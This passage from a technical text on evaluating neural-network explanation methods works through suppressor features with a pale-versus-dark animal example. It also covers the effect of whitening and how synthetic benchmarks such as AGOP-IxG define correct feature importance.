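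Success on planted features is therefore weak evidence that a method will find natural ones. Failure seems more informative, because a method that misses a strong, isolated feature is unlikely to do better with a weak one. Casper and colleagues hesitate to draw even that conclusion, because they used only twelve triggers and the results may depend on the survey's design. That caution applies more to the survey than to the comparison with the edge detector, which did not involve people.

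Experimenters can make the planted features harder to detect by lowering their frequency in class A from 90% towards 50%, or by adding other useful features. This lets them find the weakest feature that a method still detects, which is more useful than knowing whether it detects an obvious one.

### Suppressor features

A network can also rely on a feature that is unrelated to the class. Suppose it has to tell pale animals (A) from dark ones (B) in photographs taken under varying light. Let s be the colour of the coat, 1 for pale and −1 for dark, and let n be the lighting, which varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 3. The network receives two numbers:

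x₁ = s + n, the brightness of the animal in the photograph, and
x₂ = n, the brightness of the background.

Subtracting the background x₂ from x₁ gives x₁ − x₂ = s, so the boundary x₁ − x₂ = 0 separates the classes perfectly. The features have equally large weights, 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Yet the background is equally bright for both classes, so x₂ alone predicts the class no better than guessing. A feature like x₂ is a suppressor, because its only use is to cancel noise in another feature.

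The network depends on the background, x₂. A photograph with x₁ = −2 and x₂ = −3 has a margin of 1, so the prediction is A. Replacing x₂ with its average of 0 changes the margin to −2 and the prediction to B. Doing this to every photograph reduces accuracy from 100% to 63%. A faithful explanation must therefore include the background. But it would be wrong to conclude from the negative weight on x₂ that pale animals have darker backgrounds.

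Faithfulness to the model and truth about the data are two separate questions, and a feature can have any combination of answers.

| | The feature on its own says something about the class | The feature on its own says nothing about the class |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing it alone changes predictions** | a cue the model uses, possibly a shortcut | a suppressor |
| **Changing it alone does not change predictions** | a cue the model ignores | an irrelevant feature |

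*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) cites work by Wilming and colleagues showing that popular explanation methods systematically give importance to suppressors, even for linear models. Whether this is a fault depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer. The paper's benchmark hides tetrominoes (the shapes from Tetris) in pictures and counts only these shapes as correct. A method that reports a suppressor in the background loses points, even if the network uses it, but would gain points in a test that measures the effect of changing each feature.

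For the photographs of animals, we can answer the two questions with separate lists. The weights, 1 and −1, describe how the model uses each feature. The covariances describe how each feature varies with the margin in the data. Since the margin equals s, the covariance is 1 for the animal's brightness and 0 for the background's. If we gave only the weights, people might misread them as a description of animals, and if we gave only the covariances, people would not see that the model depends on the background.

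The distinction matters most when people act on an explanation. *Feature salience* cites Haufe and colleagues' warning that suppressors lead to false discoveries about causes and to useless advice. In this example, a darker background would change the prediction for a dark animal to "pale" without changing the animal's coat.

*Feature salience* also points out that explanations alone can't distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut. If a method highlights a watermark, the network may be using it to recognise the class or only to cancel noise. More data can help tell the two apart, because a model does not necessarily get worse on data that lack the suppressor. For example, if every animal is photographed under the same light, n is always 0 and the margin is still s, so the network makes no mistakes. But a network that recognised huskies by the snow would do worse on photographs without snow.

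Suppressors also affect the control in the planted-feature test. A stripe that is equally common in both classes may still be useful to the network if it is related to a source of noise. The experimenter therefore has to check that the second network ignores it.

### Can preprocessing remove suppressors?

Whitening replaces the original features with combinations that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* examines whether whitening data before training makes explanations focus on the features that distinguish the classes.

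The animal example shows why whitening may not be enough. One common version of whitening keeps each new feature as close as possible to the original one. It changes the two weights from 1 and −1 to 0.8 and −0.6, so the second feature's weight is still three-quarters the size of the first's. If the standard deviation of the lighting is σ, this fraction is σ/(1 + σ). Whitening therefore helps least when the lighting varies most, which is when the suppressor is most useful to the network.

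Another version subtracts the part of x₁ that x₂ can predict. The first new feature is then x₁ − x₂, and the second gets zero weight, but only because the suppressor is already part of the first. A user who still thought of the first feature as the animal's brightness would misunderstand the model.

### What counts as a correct answer

The way an experimenter calculates the correct answer can favour one kind of explanation. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests explanations on three synthetic datasets, each with three classes and 20 features. In the linear dataset, each class's score is a weighted sum of the same five features, and the label is the class with the highest score after noise is added. The correct importance of a feature is its weight in the score of the class being explained, multiplied by how far the feature is from its average.

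Under this definition, as in all explanations of single scores, a feature can count as important for A even if it raises B's score almost as much. For the boundary between A and B, the benchmark should instead use the difference between the feature's weights in the two scores.

For the nonlinear datasets, *AGOP-IxG* multiplies the gradient of the true score by the input. The paper's own explanation method is also based on multiplying gradients by inputs, so it may have an advantage over methods that define importance differently.

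Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure what happens when part of the input is missing, so they don't have to assume a linear model. They tested nine widely used explanation methods on black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations. But if a model recognises a bird by either its beak or its wings, their measure gives both parts zero importance. Removing parts in pairs as well as one at a time would solve this, but would require many more tests.

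Several of the experiments above used planted boundaries made of flat pieces, which suit methods that fit hyperplanes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) includes synthetic data that flat pieces fail to describe. Its nine synthetic designs vary how strongly the features depend on each other and how strongly they interact. The interactions come from x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 0.8x₅x₆, which no sum of separate effects of each feature can reproduce.

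The term x₁x₂ alone shows why. If the two features are independent and each averages 0, the average of x₁x₂ is 0 for any fixed value of either feature. Both features therefore appear irrelevant in an explanation that adds up separate effects. But if the class is A when x₁x₂ is positive and B when it is negative, the two features together determine the class.

The boundary in this example consists of the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. A method that fits a hyperplane near (0, 2) will correctly find that the sign of x₁ decides between the classes there. It won't reveal that the effect reverses near (0, −2), where a positive x₁ leads to B instead of A.

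In the test with three classes, the experimenter could also plant two marks, each present in half of the pictures of both A and B, so that they match in A (both present or both absent) and differ in B. Neither mark alone would then help distinguish A from B. A good explanation would have to identify both marks and show that the class depends on whether they match, which a single list of weights cannot do.
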